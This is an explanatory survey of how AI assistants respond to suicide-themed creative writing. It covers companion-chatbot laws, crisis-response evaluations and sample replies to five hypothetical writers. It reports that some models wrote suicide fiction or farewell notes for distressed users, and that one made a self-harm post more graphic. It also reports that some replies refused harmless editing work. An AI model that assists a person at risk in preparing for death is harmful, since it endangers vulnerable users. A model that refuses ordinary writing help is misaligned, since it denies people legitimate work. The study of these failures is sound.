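Anthropic has internal procedures for concerns that arrive by other routes, such as a report from another user. Its staff assess how specific and imminent the risk is. The protocol doesn't commit the company to contacting anyone, or explain what staff can do after that assessment. In the system prompt, Anthropic also tells Claude not to make firm promises about whether a helpline is confidential or might involve the authorities, because practice varies. Claude can still give a helpline number to someone who fears a police visit.

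### What the companion-chatbot laws demand

New York's law on AI companions took effect in November 2025, and California's SB 243 followed in January 2026.

| | California | New York |
|---|---|---|
| Chatbots covered | Those that respond in a human-like way, can meet a user's social needs and can sustain a relationship | Those designed to simulate a lasting relationship by remembering the user, asking unprompted questions about emotions and keeping up a personal dialogue |
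| Main exceptions | Customer service, productivity tools, some video-game characters and voice-controlled speakers | Customer service, and tools designed and marketed mainly for efficiency, research or technical help |
| Required protocol | Prevent suicide and self-harm content, refer users who express suicidal thoughts or self-harm to crisis services, and publish the details | Make reasonable efforts to detect and address suicidal thoughts and self-harm, and refer users to crisis services |
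| Definition of suicidal ideation | None | None, though "self-harm" includes injury without intent to die |
| Enforcement | Injured people can sue for their losses or $1,000 per violation, whichever is greater | The attorney general can seek up to $15,000 a day |

It isn't clear that either law covers a general-purpose assistant. Claude and ChatGPT can meet some people's social needs, which brings them close to California's definition, but people also use them for other tasks, such as working on spreadsheets. Anthropic seems to have either assumed that California's law applies to Claude or chosen to comply in case it does. Its protocol closely follows the law's requirements, including the use of evidence-based methods and a warning that the service may not suit minors.

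Under New York's definition, one mark of a companion is that it asks questions about emotions that go beyond a direct response to the user. An assistant that edits the widower's elegy and then asks how he is coping moves slightly closer to that definition, although asking may be the safest thing it can do. The risk of being classed as a companion is small, since a system must meet the other conditions too, but a cautious lawyer might still prefer an assistant that only edits the poem.

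The legislatures of Washington and Oregon passed companion-chatbot bills in early 2026 that also call for suicide protocols. China's internet regulator published draft rules in December 2025 that went further. If a user explicitly proposed suicide or self-harm, a human would have to take over the conversation, and the company would have to contact the user's guardian or emergency contact. This requirement would not cover most poems, because it applies only to explicit proposals.

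### Does a poem count as an expression of suicidal ideation?

In California, a company must refer a user to crisis services if the user "expresses suicidal ideation, suicide, or self-harm". A broad reading covers the widower's line, no matter who the speaker is. It might even cover the novelist's request, because the law lists suicide separately from suicidal ideation. A narrow reading covers only the user's own thoughts, so it excludes a novelist who invents a despairing character. The law exists to protect users, which favours the narrow reading. A company that wants to be safe in court will follow the broad one, and Anthropic's rule of showing the banner for fiction would satisfy either.

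New York's wording tends to support the narrow reading, because it covers what a user expresses "to the AI companion". The woman in chemotherapy may be addressing her poem to her body, her doctors or nobody. But people sometimes use poems to tell others things, and the law doesn't exclude what they say that way. An autobiographical song about cutting would more easily fall under the law, since New York includes self-injury even when the person has no wish to die.

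California's other duty is harder to reconcile with fiction. A company must have a protocol for preventing its chatbot from producing "suicidal ideation, suicide, or self-harm content". Read literally, that could cover the novelist's chapter and even a plot summary of *Romeo and Juliet*. In its protocol, Anthropic commits to preventing content that "promotes or facilitates" these things. This is a sensible interpretation, but Anthropic added the limiting words, and a court might not accept them.

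A company can meet the duty to refer by showing a banner, without changing the assistant's reply. In the fifth case, if a company showed the banner and still let its assistant write the goodbye poem, it would meet that duty, though it would probably fail in its duty to prevent harmful content.

### What liability encourages

Suppose 1,000 people ask for help with poems about death, and ten of them are expressing their own suicidal thoughts. If a company shows no banner, it could owe at least $10,000 under California's law, assuming all ten can prove the omission injured them. Showing the banner to all 1,000 costs almost nothing, and the other 990 have no claim under the law for being shown an unnecessary one.

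Starting in July 2027, California will also require companies to report each year how many crisis referrals they made. The total won't show how many of the people who got a referral needed one, or how many people in danger never got one. As a result, a company whose assistant shows a crisis banner for every elegy may look more diligent than one whose assistant reads them carefully.

The incentives that shape replies are stronger and do more damage. A family can sue over a suicide note that a chatbot wrote, but the widower is unlikely to sue because a chatbot wouldn't edit his elegy. Companies also have a commercial reason to avoid refusals, since people stop using an assistant that keeps refusing them, but losing a few users who write poetry costs a company much less than a wrongful-death case.

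Lawsuits also give companies a reason to keep recommending help, whether or not the user is listening. OpenAI has already cited, in its defence in the Raine case, the number of times ChatGPT told Adam Raine to seek help. Attempts to find out why he wasn't seeking it would be much harder to count.

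## What do current assistants do in tests?

In tests, recent AI assistants rarely encourage suicide, and they usually suggest help when a user is plainly in danger. They do less well with creative requests from distressed users. Many will write a story or poem about suicide even when the conversation suggests that the user is the person in it. Most of the evidence for this comes from one large evaluation, because few tests cover creative requests. Testers also disagree about what a good reply contains.

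### How Transluce ran its evaluation

Transluce, a San Francisco nonprofit that studies how AI models behave, published the evaluation in August 2026. It used AI models to play 157 simulated users, each with a written background and suicidal thoughts, psychosis or mania. These users held more than 50,000 conversations with 77 variants of models from eight companies, dating from May 2024 to July 2026. A typical conversation had about 20 messages, counting both sides.

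The same simulated user can tell every model the same story, which no real person could do, so differences between the results probably come from the models. Using simulated users also avoids exposing people in real danger to a chatbot that might fail them. But Transluce designed many of the users as difficult borderline cases, so its rates don't show how often the same behavior occurs in ordinary use.

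Transluce used information about real users to make its simulated ones more realistic. OpenAI and Anthropic scanned their users' chats over a set period and sent Transluce anonymised patterns, but not the conversations themselves, according to *Study*, Axios' news report on the evaluation.

Automated judges (AI models with written scoring instructions) then checked the conversations for 14 behaviours. Transluce defined these with more than 30 clinical experts from organisations such as the American Psychological Association and Crisis Text Line. Seven have a well-understood effect on people in crisis. The other seven are more exploratory, and Transluce identified them during the evaluation. Transluce checked the judges and the simulated users against human labels, automated diagnostics and the anonymised data about real use.

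Transluce signed agreements with OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind because it needed their cooperation for some of this work, which is a reason for some caution about its independence. But it has published the transcripts, over a million judging results and a template of the agreements, so readers can check the judge's decisions against what the models wrote.

### Stories, role-play and farewell notes

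The newer models did much better than their predecessors on the clearest dangers. Transluce found that they almost never endorsed or facilitated suicide, and that they connected users to human support more often. They reinforced delusions or mania in about 2 to 36% of conversations, depending on the model, compared with 69 to 82% for GPT-4o, Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5.

Creative writing and role-play about suicide remained a weakness in Transluce's evaluation. Recent models were still willing to do creative writing when details suggested that it might be about the user's own suicide. Farewell notes were a smaller problem. Recent models seldom gave practical help with preparing for death, but when they did, it tended to be with these notes. Axios reports that most models were too willing to help with both creative writing and farewell notes, which makes help with the notes sound more common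 than Transluce's summary does. The evaluation's interactive report has a table of rates for each model.

Transluce calls this kind of creative writing a grey area. That seems right, because nobody has measured how an assistant's help with a story about suicide affects a suicidal person. The story might give them some distance from the thought, as an invented speaker sometimes does, or it might make death more attractive. A farewell note to a real sister is easier to classify because it can be used outside the conversation. If the user in the fifth case got a short story about someone saying goodbye to a sister and a father, with their real names, the story could serve as the note.

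Role-play adds a further complication because an assistant playing a character has to step out of the part to ask about the user's own safety, and the user may be speaking as a character too. A poem is easier to handle because it has a clear beginning and end, and the assistant can discuss it from outside.

Transluce's chief scientist, Sarah Schwettmann, told Axios that models "aren't great at detecting" distress behind such requests and help with the task anyway. Transluce also observed that many of the remaining problems arise when a model treats the user's situation as a practical task. Missing the distress is a slightly different fault from noticing it and carrying on with the poem. The first calls for better reading of the earlier messages, and the second for better judgment about when to stop.

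During the research, a friend showed Schwettmann suicide fiction that Claude had been writing for them, in which Claude predicted how Schwettmann might react. A real person's name in the story would have been a good reason to ask whether the friend was in danger, though it doesn't prove that they were, since novelists often write about their friends.

Assistants have written such things before. In a 2025 test of the advice ChatGPT gives teenagers, a researcher asked it to make a social media post about self-harm "more raw and graphic". ChatGPT agreed and wrote a poem, according to PBS's *Study says ChatGPT giving teens dangerous advice on drugs, alcohol and suicide*. This failure was easier to recognise than the one involving the 16-year-old's song because the request stated its purpose openly.

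### Help and harm in one reply

In the fifth case, an assistant could write the goodbye poem, say that it is worried about the user, and add a crisis line's number. Under Transluce's approach, one judge could credit the reply for connecting the user to human support while another marked it down for helping them prepare to die. A single overall mark would not show both judgments.

Axios reports that responses combining harmful text with an expression of concern are becoming more common. Older models were more likely to produce the harmful text without expressing any concern. The improvement is modest, because a crisis line number doesn't undo the harm of a finished goodbye poem.

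It might also matter whether the assistant asks about the user's safety before or after writing the poem. If it asks first and waits for an answer, the user has a reason to reply because they don't have the poem yet. Transluce's headline results don't separate the two cases.

### Consumer apps and developer access

Most outside testers reach a model through its API, the service that developers use to build it into their own products. Ordinary users reach it through an app, where the company adds a system prompt, classifiers and banners. Transluce had special access that let it compare the two, and it found that models were not generally safer in the consumer apps, apart from showing banners with crisis resources.

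This is a little surprising, because a system prompt can change what a model does. Anthropic (2026) found that Claude Sonnet 5.5 acknowledged other points of view in 41.4% of its answers to political questions through the API and 60.2% in the Claude app, where the system prompt includes an instruction to be even-handed. Claude's system prompt also contains many instructions about wellbeing. The models may already do most of what those instructions require, or the instructions may be too general to help with a particular poem.

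If Transluce is right, API tests are a better guide to how the apps behave than critics of those tests might think. The novelist would get much the same chapter through the API or the app, though the app would show a banner beside it. The comparison between old and new models is less certain, because GPT-4o and its contemporaries had left the consumer apps by the time of the evaluation and Transluce could test them only through the API. The ChatGPT that Gordon and Raine used may have behaved differently from the models Transluce tested.

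### What Anthropic and OpenAI report

In late 2025, Anthropic published test results for its Claude models at the time. It tested them without the system prompt to see their underlying tendencies. Some tests used a single message, and others used longer conversations in which the user gradually revealed more. The hardest test used real conversations about suicide, self-harm or other mental health struggles that users had shared through the feedback button. Older models had handled some of these badly. The newer model had to continue each conversation from the middle, reading the earlier replies as its own, and Anthropic checked whether it could recover.

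| Model | Appropriate replies to a single message with clear risk | Appropriate in longer conversations | Appropriate when taking over a real conversation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 97.2% | 56% | 36% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 98.7% | 78% | 73% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 98.6% | 86% | 91% |

On single messages, the older Opus 4.1 looked almost as good as its successor. The difference appeared in the longer tests, which are closer to how people work on a poem, over many drafts and remarks. The recovery test is especially relevant to the fifth case, because an assistant that has spent an hour polishing a farewell has to be able to stop, even though all its earlier replies favor continuing.

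The models almost never refused harmless requests, such as questions about research on suicide prevention. Opus 4.5 refused 0.075% of them. Anthropic published scores for clearly dangerous and clearly harmless requests, but not for the ambiguous group, which includes fiction. Readers can therefore infer little from these scores about how Claude would have treated any of the five users, except perhaps the last.

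OpenAI's figures from the same period are similarly limited because they don't show how the models handled fiction. *OpenAI data suggests 1 million users discuss suicide with ChatGPT weekly*, a news story from 2025, reports a test on more than 1,000 difficult conversations about mental health. A new version of GPT-5 behaved as OpenAI wanted in 92% of them, compared with 27% for the version released that August. A change that large in a few months suggests that training can quickly correct a specific fault once a company has decided what behaviour it wants.

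OpenAI and Anthropic each chose their own test conversations and their own definition of a good reply, so OpenAI's higher score (92% against Anthropic's 86%) is not evidence that ChatGPT was safer. Claude Opus 4.1's scores ranged from 36% to 97% across Anthropic's own tests.

### Recognising distress and acting on it

Independent tests that give every company's models the same conversations allow a fairer comparison. *DistressBench* (Rein, Oathout and colleagues, 2026) tested 25 models on 718 conversations about suicide and self-harm. Clinicians and crisis counsellors wrote the users' messages. The user sends one message in 299 of the conversations and three in nearly all the rest. For each conversation, a clinician approved a checklist of things the reply should do and gave each a weight from 1 to 20. A model's score is the weight of the items it satisfied, divided by the total weight.

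Three AI judges voted on each item. On a sample of 75 conversations, the judges agreed with clinicians somewhat better than the clinicians agreed with one another. The best model, Meta's Muse Spark 1.2, scored 88.4%, and the median model scored 71.4%. Clinicians who could see the checklist prepared replies that scored 98.7%.

| What the items covered | Median model | Best score by any model |
|---|---|---|
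| Not shaming or lecturing the user | 98.2% | 99.2% |
| Making no harmful suggestions | 94.5% | 97.0% |
| Responding with compassion | 85.2% | 96.9% |
| Recognising the distress | 82.5% | 93.3% |
| Giving suitable crisis resources | 70.3% | 86.6% |
| Offering steps to reduce the distress | 46.0% | 74.6% |
| Explaining that the assistant isn't a clinician | 8.3% | 84.6% |

The models were good at avoiding harm but less good at doing something useful. Rein and colleagues found that models missed at least one item about resources in 35.3% of the conversations in which they met every item for recognising the crisis.

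In the third of conversations with a missed item, the assistants still usually directed users to human help. The researchers examined 200 of these conversations and found that the assistant had done so in 94.5% of them and had named a crisis line or emergency service in 77%. If the sample is typical, the models offered no human help in about 2% of the conversations in which they had fully recognised the crisis. More often, they gave general advice where the clinician wanted a specific service or safety step.

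Part of the shortfall also arises because the judges marked only the last reply. A model that named a crisis line in its first reply and then talked with the user about something else lost the marks. This happened in 21% of the longer conversations in the sample. Some clinicians would see the last reply as incomplete, and others would think it tactful not to repeat the crisis line.

None of DistressBench's 23 categories is creative writing. Two categories, grief (21 conversations) and non-suicidal self-injury (20 conversations), resemble cases in this survey of five users. Models scored lowest on self-injury, averaging 62.8%. They may therefore also respond poorly to the 16-year-old's song about cutting, although a song may call for a different reply than a plain statement would.

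VERA-MH, an earlier open-source test, covers only suicidal ideation. An AI model plays characters designed by clinicians, and an AI judge scores every conversation out of 100 using the same five-part guide. Rein and colleagues cite a study that used it to test ten general-purpose models. The models were best at detecting risk, but none scored more than 30 on guiding the user to human care. VERA-MH wasn't designed to study creative requests either. The judge would apply the same standards to a character who wanted help with a poem as to one who wanted to talk.

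### When a newer model only seems better

Claude Fable 5.1 scored 71.6% on DistressBench, and its predecessor, Fable 5, scored 69.4%. The newer model scored higher because it answered more often. Fable 5 returned a blank final reply in 7.5% of attempts, and Rein and colleagues scored blanks as zero because a person in crisis would experience them as silence. On the 668 conversations that both models answered, Fable 5.1 scored slightly lower than Fable 5, at 72.6% against 74.9%.

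Fable 5 gave no final reply in 34% of attempts at conversations where the user's distress was escalating, but in fewer than 1% of attempts at conversations about planning suicide. Something, perhaps a filter, seemed to be reacting to agitation instead of danger. A filter like that might block a reply to a furious elegy but allow one to a calm goodbye poem.

Rein and colleagues couldn't tell whether the filter was Anthropic's or part of the service they used to access the model, and people using the Claude app may never have encountered it. Still, a test that treated every refusal as safe would have counted each of those missing replies as a success.

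### What counts as a good reply

Tests differ widely on how often chatbots refer people to help. All 17 chatbots in Nepal and colleagues' study recommended seeking help, nearly always in the first reply. In DistressBench, models missed something about resources in a third of the crises they recognised, and no model scored above 30 out of 100 on VERA-MH. The models and conversations differ, but much of the gap probably comes from what the testers counted. Mentioning a crisis line is much easier than naming the right service at the right point and in a way that helps the user reach it.

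The differences matter more for creative requests, because one tester may reward a reply for doing what another penalises. Suppose the widower sends his elegy to two assistants. One suggests a better third stanza, then gently asks whether the line about following his wife reflects something he has been thinking about. The other declines to edit the poem, says it is concerned that he may be thinking of suicide, explains that it isn't a clinician and refers him to the 988 crisis line. The table scores both replies with an invented checklist in the style of DistressBench.

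| Item | Weight | Edits the poem and asks about the line | Declines and gives 988 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recognises that he may be thinking of dying | 18 | 18 | 18 |
| Shows compassion | 12 | 12 | 12 |
| Gives a crisis line | 18 | 0 | 18 |
| Offers a step to reduce distress | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| Explains that it isn't a clinician | 4 | 0 | 4 |
| Avoids lecturing | 8 | 8 | 8 |
| Makes no harmful suggestion | 10 | 10 | 10 |
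| Total | 80 | 48 (60%) | 70 (88%) |

The assistant that refused scores much higher on DistressBench. None of the benchmark's seven kinds of item covers whether the assistant did what the user asked. This is reasonable for a test about people in crisis, but it means the widower's stanza earns no credit.

On a test of over-refusal such as XSTest, the results would be reversed, because the first assistant complied and the second refused. The first would probably also do better under Anthropic's standard for longer conversations, which credits clarifying questions and resources that aren't overbearing, and penalises refusing too much. Arnaiz-Rodriguez and colleagues, who found that models relied on formulaic replies that often didn't fit the user's situation, might have doubts about the second. Sentio's *Are Large Language Models Clinically Safe in Mental Health Crises?* gives credit for inviting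 the user to keep talking, which the first assistant did, but also for naming a specific resource, which it didn't do.

If the widower had earlier said something that suggested he might be suicidal, Transluce's judges might mark the first assistant down for continuing to help with the poem. Otherwise, they would have little reason to. Of all these approaches, Transluce's is the closest to how a careful human reader would judge the reply, because the same edit can be right or wrong depending on the rest of the conversation.

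Even the first assistant's score of 60% depends on a generous reading, because it asked about the line without saying outright that the widower might be suicidal. Rein and colleagues found that the clinicians who helped to check DistressBench agreed less on recognising distress than on any other kind of item, apparently because some wanted the reply to name the distress and others accepted a reply that acted on it. A strict judge would take away the 18 points, and the first assistant would drop to 38%. With poems, a tactful question is often the best way to show recognition, so a strict rule would penalise the approach that writing teachers use.

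Clinicians also disagree about whole replies. When three of them said whether they would send replies from the calibration set, their agreement was hardly better than chance. The replies they would send met 66.5% of the checklist items on average, compared with 58.2% for those they wouldn't. This difference is small, so a high checklist score is only weak evidence that a clinician would approve of a reply.

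Longer replies also tended to score higher, since a model that isn't given the checklist will meet more of it by raising more points. Muse Spark 1.2 wrote a median of 747 words per reply, more than twice as many as the typical model, and it fell from first place to seventh when the researchers adjusted for length. The adjustment may be too harsh, because a safety plan takes space. But someone who asked about one stanza would be unlikely to read 747 words about their safety, and someone in crisis might be unable to.

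Rein and colleagues showed models their own flawed replies beside ones that scored better on the clinicians' checklist. Without seeing the checklist, the models mostly chose their own replies as the better message to send. When shown the missing item, they could usually identify the reply that satisfied it. For items about resources, they wrote in 39% of their explanations that leaving the item out had been right. They may have just preferred their own style, and they did tend to prefer longer replies. Rein and colleagues leave open whether the models or the checklist is right, since their experiment couldn't settle a clinical question.

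### What simulated users leave out

The big advantage of testing with a simulated user is that the tester knows whether the user is suicidal. If the character's written background says so, a model that treats the elegy as an exercise in metre has made a mistake. Nobody knows this about a real writer like the widower, and he may not know it himself.

A test with a simulated user shows how a model responds to signs that somebody decided to include. A simulated novelist in trouble will usually give some sign, because a character who never did would be useless for testing. Real people can be much harder to read. The chief executive of Mpathic, a company that tests chatbots with clinicians, told Axios (*AI chatbots struggle with subtle mental health cues*, 2026) that most people don't state their risk directly but show it through "subtle behaviors over time". A conversation of three messages is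 certainly too short to show such behaviors, and one of twenty may be too.

DistressBench uses messages that a clinician wrote in advance, so if an assistant asks the user what a line means, the next message can't respond to the question. Transluce's simulated users do respond, which makes them better suited to testing an assistant that asks questions. But an AI model playing a grieving man may answer more readily than a real grieving man would, because it has no embarrassment to overcome and no fear that someone will send the police.

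Simulated users also have no stake in the poem, so tests with them can't show whether the edit was good, whether the woman in chemotherapy recognised herself in the new ending, or whether a helpline number made her close the app. Transluce's users were all in some kind of crisis, so its results on creative writing don't show how often a model would wrongly turn away a writer who was safe, and a model that refused every dark story would score very well.

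Finally, tests with simulated users can't measure what happens to a person after the conversation. A judge can assess only the reply itself, such as whether it facilitated preparation for death or offered a route to human help. If an assistant wrote a farewell note, that is bad enough to matter without further proof. But to move ambiguous stories out of the grey area, one would need to know whether helping with them makes people safer or less safe, and these tests can't show that.

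One comparison suggests that test results can differ greatly from results in real use. The researchers who audited conversations on Ash, the mental-health app, also gave it test prompts about suicide and self-injury. The app failed far more often on these prompts than with real users. Test prompts are usually harder than everyday messages, which would explain much of the difference.

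## How should an assistant answer?

An assistant should usually help with the poem or story, ask one plain question if something suggests that the despair is the writer's own, and refuse to help someone who may be suicidal with a farewell text. No trial has compared this approach with the alternatives, so the case for it rests on separate evidence about writing, asking and refusing.

### Four positions

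Some people think an assistant should treat creative work as just creative work unless the user says otherwise. Altman (2025) comes close to this position in *Teen safety, freedom, and privacy*, where he wants ChatGPT to treat adults "like adults". The best argument for this approach is that dark writing is such a weak sign of danger that an assistant that reacts to it will mostly trouble people who are safe. The approach also lets writers decide how much to reveal. But it relies on users to say that they are suicidal, which suicidal people often keep to themselves. The assistant would give the widower good notes on his third stanza but wouldn't ask him about the line.

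An assistant could instead check on everyone who writes about suicide. Anthropic does something like this with its banner, though not in Claude's replies. Ursula Whiteside told Frances that she and other specialists want chatbots to make clear that they are machines whenever suicidal thoughts come up, and to keep directing people to humans they trust and to crisis lines. An assistant that checks on everyone doesn't have to guess who is in distress, and it singles nobody out. But while a doctor asks once per appointment, an assistant might ask a crime novelist the same question after every death in the book, and the novelist would soon stop reading the question.

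Others think the assistant should decline suicide-themed writing once there are signs of risk. Austin Gordon's mother is asking a court for something stricter. Axios, reporting on Transluce's evaluation, points out that a hotline or an expression of concern doesn't solve the problem if the assistant still supplies the text. Nobody knows whether writing suicide fiction with a machine makes a suicidal person safer, and a wrong guess could lead to a death. A flat rule is also easier to test than good judgement. Its weakness is that "signs of risk" is hard to define. If past depression counts, someone who has recovered can't get help with a poem about recovering, but if only a stated plan counts, the rule will miss most of the people it is meant to protect.

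The remaining option is to match the response to the evidence. *From Risk Avoidance to User Empowerment in AI Mental Health Crisis Support* (Kaveladze, Ghosh and colleagues, 2026) gives the fullest argument for it. The paper's model is the teachers, religious leaders and peers who train as community helpers, learning to notice warning signs, listen, and connect people with support. A chatbot in this role would ask users directly about their level of risk, respond in proportion, and not refuse difficult topics. The paper does not test this approach in a trial, and two of its authors work for a company that sells this kind of training.

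*AI and Suicide Prevention* (Saltz and Leibowicz, 2026) takes a similar view. It is a primer for a workshop that the nonprofit Partnership on AI held in March 2026. The more than 50 participants included people from AI companies and mental health organisations, as well as people who had been suicidal. The primer describes stepped care, which starts with the least intensive help that is likely to work and adds more if needed. It also warns that an assistant may do harm if it cuts off a conversation in a crisis. It has no rule for poems or fiction, so anyone applying stepped care to an elegy has to work out the steps.

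Matching the response to the evidence of distress seems the best general policy, because it uses what the user has said outside the poem. But this policy depends on the assistant's judgement, which has been unreliable in tests with creative requests, so farewell texts need a fixed limit.

### When a question is worth asking

Suppose a check-in costs a safe writer *C*, in annoyance and interruption, and brings a writer at risk a benefit *B*. If the chance that the user is at risk is *p*, the expected benefit is *pB* and the expected cost is (1 − *p*)*C*. Asking is worthwhile when the benefit is larger, which happens when

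*p* > *C* / (*B* + *C*).

If *B* is 50 times *C*, the threshold is 1/51, or about 2%. An assistant that knows nothing about a user except that they use ChatGPT might start from OpenAI's figure of 0.15%. Signs of danger would then have to multiply the odds by about 13 to justify a question. If 1% of people who bring elegies are at risk, a line that doubled the odds would be enough.

The same formula gives very different results for other steps. The harms and benefits below are invented, and one unit is the harm of asking a gentle question to a writer who is not at risk.

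| Step | Cost to a safe writer | Benefit to a writer at risk | Worthwhile when the chance of risk exceeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ask one question while editing | 1 | 50 | 2% |
| Decline to edit an elegy | 20 | 20 | 50% |
| Decline a goodbye poem to living relatives | 20 | 180 | 10% |
| Alert a parent or the emergency services | 300 | 300 | 50% |

An assistant should have a higher threshold for refusing than for asking a question, because a refusal takes something away from every writer who isn't at risk. It should also count only the benefit that refusing adds to asking. Declining the elegy adds little because the widower already has his draft, but declining the goodbye poem may withhold something the user needs in order to act.

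An alert could save a life, but it could also send the police to a girl's home over an old poem. Saltz and Leibowicz add that fear of a forced rescue can stop people from disclosing a crisis at all, so alerts can harm even people who have only heard about them.

"At risk" here has to mean that the person is having suicidal thoughts now, not that they will die by suicide. Saltz and Leibowicz quote Robert Litman, who co-founded the first suicide prevention centre, as saying that only three or four of every hundred people at high risk die by suicide over the next couple of years. If *p* meant the chance of death, almost nobody would reach the threshold for a refusal.

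The rule stops working when the downsides of asking add up. Suppose a poet brings 30 poems in a month and the assistant asks about suicide each time. If the 30 questions together do no more good than one, the threshold for asking every time is 30/(50 + 30), or 37.5%. An assistant should therefore ask again only when it learns something new.

It is also weak because nobody has measured *B*. If a question does 500 times as much good as harm, the threshold falls to 0.2%, and the assistant should ask nearly everyone who writes a sad poem. If only one person in five answers truthfully, a benefit of 50 shrinks to 10 and the threshold rises to 9%. Speaking of Suicide's *Chatbots and Suicide* (2025) mentions a study in which 3% of participants said, without being asked about suicide, that a chatbot had stopped them from attempting it. This suggests that the benefit of talking to a chatbot can be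 large, but it doesn't show how much of that benefit comes from being asked a question.

The chance that the writer is at risk is also uncertain. Partnership on AI's *How AI Companies are Handling Suicide and Self-Harm Today* warns that any assessment is poor at predicting actual suicide and self-harm. The formula can't determine how an assistant should respond to a particular elegy, but it does give a reason to be quick to ask, slower to refuse and slowest to involve other people.

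### The reply, in order

The assistant should start with specific feedback on the work, such as which image is weakest and why. This gives the writer what they came for and makes a later question sound like it comes from a reader who has paid attention. But the assistant should ask about a line that looks forward to tomorrow before suggesting that the writer cut it.

While it reads, the assistant should weigh who is speaking, what the user has said outside the text, and what the text is for. An invented speaker, no personal remarks and a publisher's deadline all suggest that the distress isn't the user's own. It is more likely to be his if the speaker has the same job and has also lost his wife, or if the user mentions that he hasn't slept since Sunday. The purpose of the text can matter more than the other two, since a text meant as a farewell may sound cheerful.

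If these signs suggest that the distress is the writer's own, the assistant should ask one plain question, because several at once would make a conversation about a poem feel like filling out a form. Reviews have found no evidence that asking about suicide plants the idea. Saltz and Leibowicz describe Question, Persuade, Refer, a method that teaches ordinary people to ask questions like "are you thinking of hurting yourself?" If the sign is slight, asking what a line means may be enough. If it is stronger, the assistant should use the word "suicide" or say "ending your life", because a vague question about how someone is coping is easy to answer with "fine".

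The assistant then has to act on the answer. If the user says no and nothing contradicts them, the assistant should believe them and go back to the poem. If the user says they sometimes wish they were dead, that is serious but not necessarily an emergency. Stamatis and colleagues used an AI judge whose instructions describe such thoughts as common in therapy. Under those instructions, a past wish to be dead is level 1 and a present one is level 2, while levels 3 and 4 are reserved for cases with planning or preparation, such as giving away possessions. At level 2, an assistant could ask what has been happening and who else knows, and mention a crisis line, while still working on the elegy.

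If the user has a plan or means to act soon, the assistant should stop working on the poem or story. Whiteside suggests that the chatbot say "Let's get you through the next 10 minutes" and offer to connect the person with a crisis line. She wants chatbots to push harder for human contact as distress rises. Saltz and Leibowicz recommend a "warm handoff", in which the helper introduces the person to the next source of care instead of giving them a number. Most assistants can't do that, but they can stay in the conversation while the user rings, or help the user decide what to say first. Kaveladze and colleagues suggest practising the call.

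Many users will decline outside help. In Nepal and colleagues' tests, Claude Opus 5 gave crisis lines to a user who mentioned suicide. When the user preferred to keep talking, it said it would stay and asked whether they were safe, but it stopped mentioning outside help. It would have done better to ask why they didn't want to call, since someone who fears the police needs different help from someone who thinks their problems are too small. Nepal and colleagues find it hard to justify giving up after one refusal, but they don't think repeating the suggestion is enough. None of the 17 chatbots combined persistence, attention to safety, clarity about its own limits and curiosity about the user's reasons. Kaveladze and colleagues would let the conversation continue when a user sees it as their best available help, but would still have the chatbot recommend emergency care when appropriate, even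 if the user objects.

Two limits apply whether or not the user seems to be at risk. The assistant should leave out details of method, which a story rarely needs, and it should not praise death as a solution. A character may believe that dying will bring peace, but the story doesn't have to present him as right. Whiteside's example of romantic language is "going home", a phrase common in hymns. It may well be harmless in an elegy for a wife who died of a stroke, but in a poem about the user's own death it makes suicide sound like a return to somewhere safe.

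The assistant shouldn't polish a farewell text for someone at risk. This includes correcting the spelling, translating it, making it rhyme or putting it into a short story that keeps the real names. The assistant can offer to help with a different piece of writing instead. For example, someone who wants words for their sister might accept help with a two-line message asking her to ring tonight.

### The five cases

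The sample replies below are illustrations. They are shorter than most real replies would be, and no assistant produced them.

Nothing suggests that the woman in chemotherapy is suicidal, but an editor would want to know what she means by "let go".

> The second stanza is the strongest because the body stops complaining and starts to bargain. I'd cut "weary" from line four, since the line already sounds tired. In the ending, what does the body want to be let go from?

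She may name the nausea, or the drip stand. If she says "everything", the assistant can ask whether she means the treatment or being alive. Suppose she had also mentioned that she won't be there for the next round and hasn't told anyone. She might have decided to stop treatment, which is her right, or she might be planning to die sooner. The assistant should ask which before it discusses the ending. If she wants to stop treatment, it can help her work out how to tell her doctors.

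The widower's line about following his wife appears autobiographical, and his loss is recent enough that he is writing about it. The chance that he is at risk is probably above 2%, so the assistant should make the edit he requested and ask him about the line.

> The third stanza weakens when it leaves the kitchen. You could keep her coat on its hook until the last line. I also want to ask about the line where you follow her. Some people who lose a wife or husband have thoughts of ending their own life. Have you had thoughts like that?

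If he says no, the assistant should go back to the coat. If he had mentioned finding a new home for the dog this week, which can be a form of preparation, the assistant should ask the question first and turn to the stanza only after he answers.

The content of the 16-year-old's song needs more care. An assistant can help with the anger and loneliness in it without writing lyrics that describe an injury or present cutting as a relief. This reply assumes that the service accepts 16-year-olds and lets them write about self-harm, and not every company allows both.

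> The chorus works because it's short and angry, so I'd keep it short. I'd replace the line about the cut with the moment before it, when the singer is standing in the hall and nobody looks up. Is this about something that's happening to you now? If it is, we could work out which adult would be easiest to tell.

If the teenager were to say they had cut themselves tonight, the assistant should leave the song for later. It should ask whether the wound needs medical attention and whether they wanted to die, since the injury alone doesn't show whether they did, and urge them to find an adult in the house.

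The novelist has given no sign of danger, so the assistant should write the chapter without asking about the novelist's personal life. It can mention its writing choices as matters of craft.

> This chapter follows his sister, who makes tea for two before she notices how quiet the house is. I don't show the death. If you'd rather follow him through the afternoon, I can write his conversation with the neighbour instead.

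The assistant should still take care, because a published novel has other readers, and the American Foundation for Suicide Prevention reminds storytellers that some of their audience will already be in crisis. The answer would change if the novelist wanted the chapter to end with a letter to her own brother, under his real name. She may be borrowing from life, as novelists do, but the assistant should ask her about that before writing the letter.

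The user in the fifth case has said they see no way to go on and wants a goodbye poem to named relatives. The assistant should not write the poem, even if the user promises to call someone afterwards.

> I won't write this goodbye, because you told me earlier that you can't see a way on. Are you thinking of killing yourself today? If you're in the US, please call or text 988 now. If you're anywhere else, please call your local emergency number. I'm a machine, so I can't come and sit with you, but your sister might. I can help you text her, and I'll keep answering while you wait.

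Without the earlier remark, this would be an ordinary request, and the most likely explanation might be a move abroad. The assistant could ask about the occasion, as anyone commissioned to write a poem would, and then write it.

### Minors

Kaveladze and colleagues limit their proposals to adults and older adolescents, and say younger children need stricter safeguards and less freedom to choose. Saltz and Leibowicz leave open whether a 13-year-old and a 17-year-old should have the same protections. An assistant could reasonably help a 17-year-old with a sad song and be much more cautious with a 13-year-old, who may have less experience of bad feelings passing.

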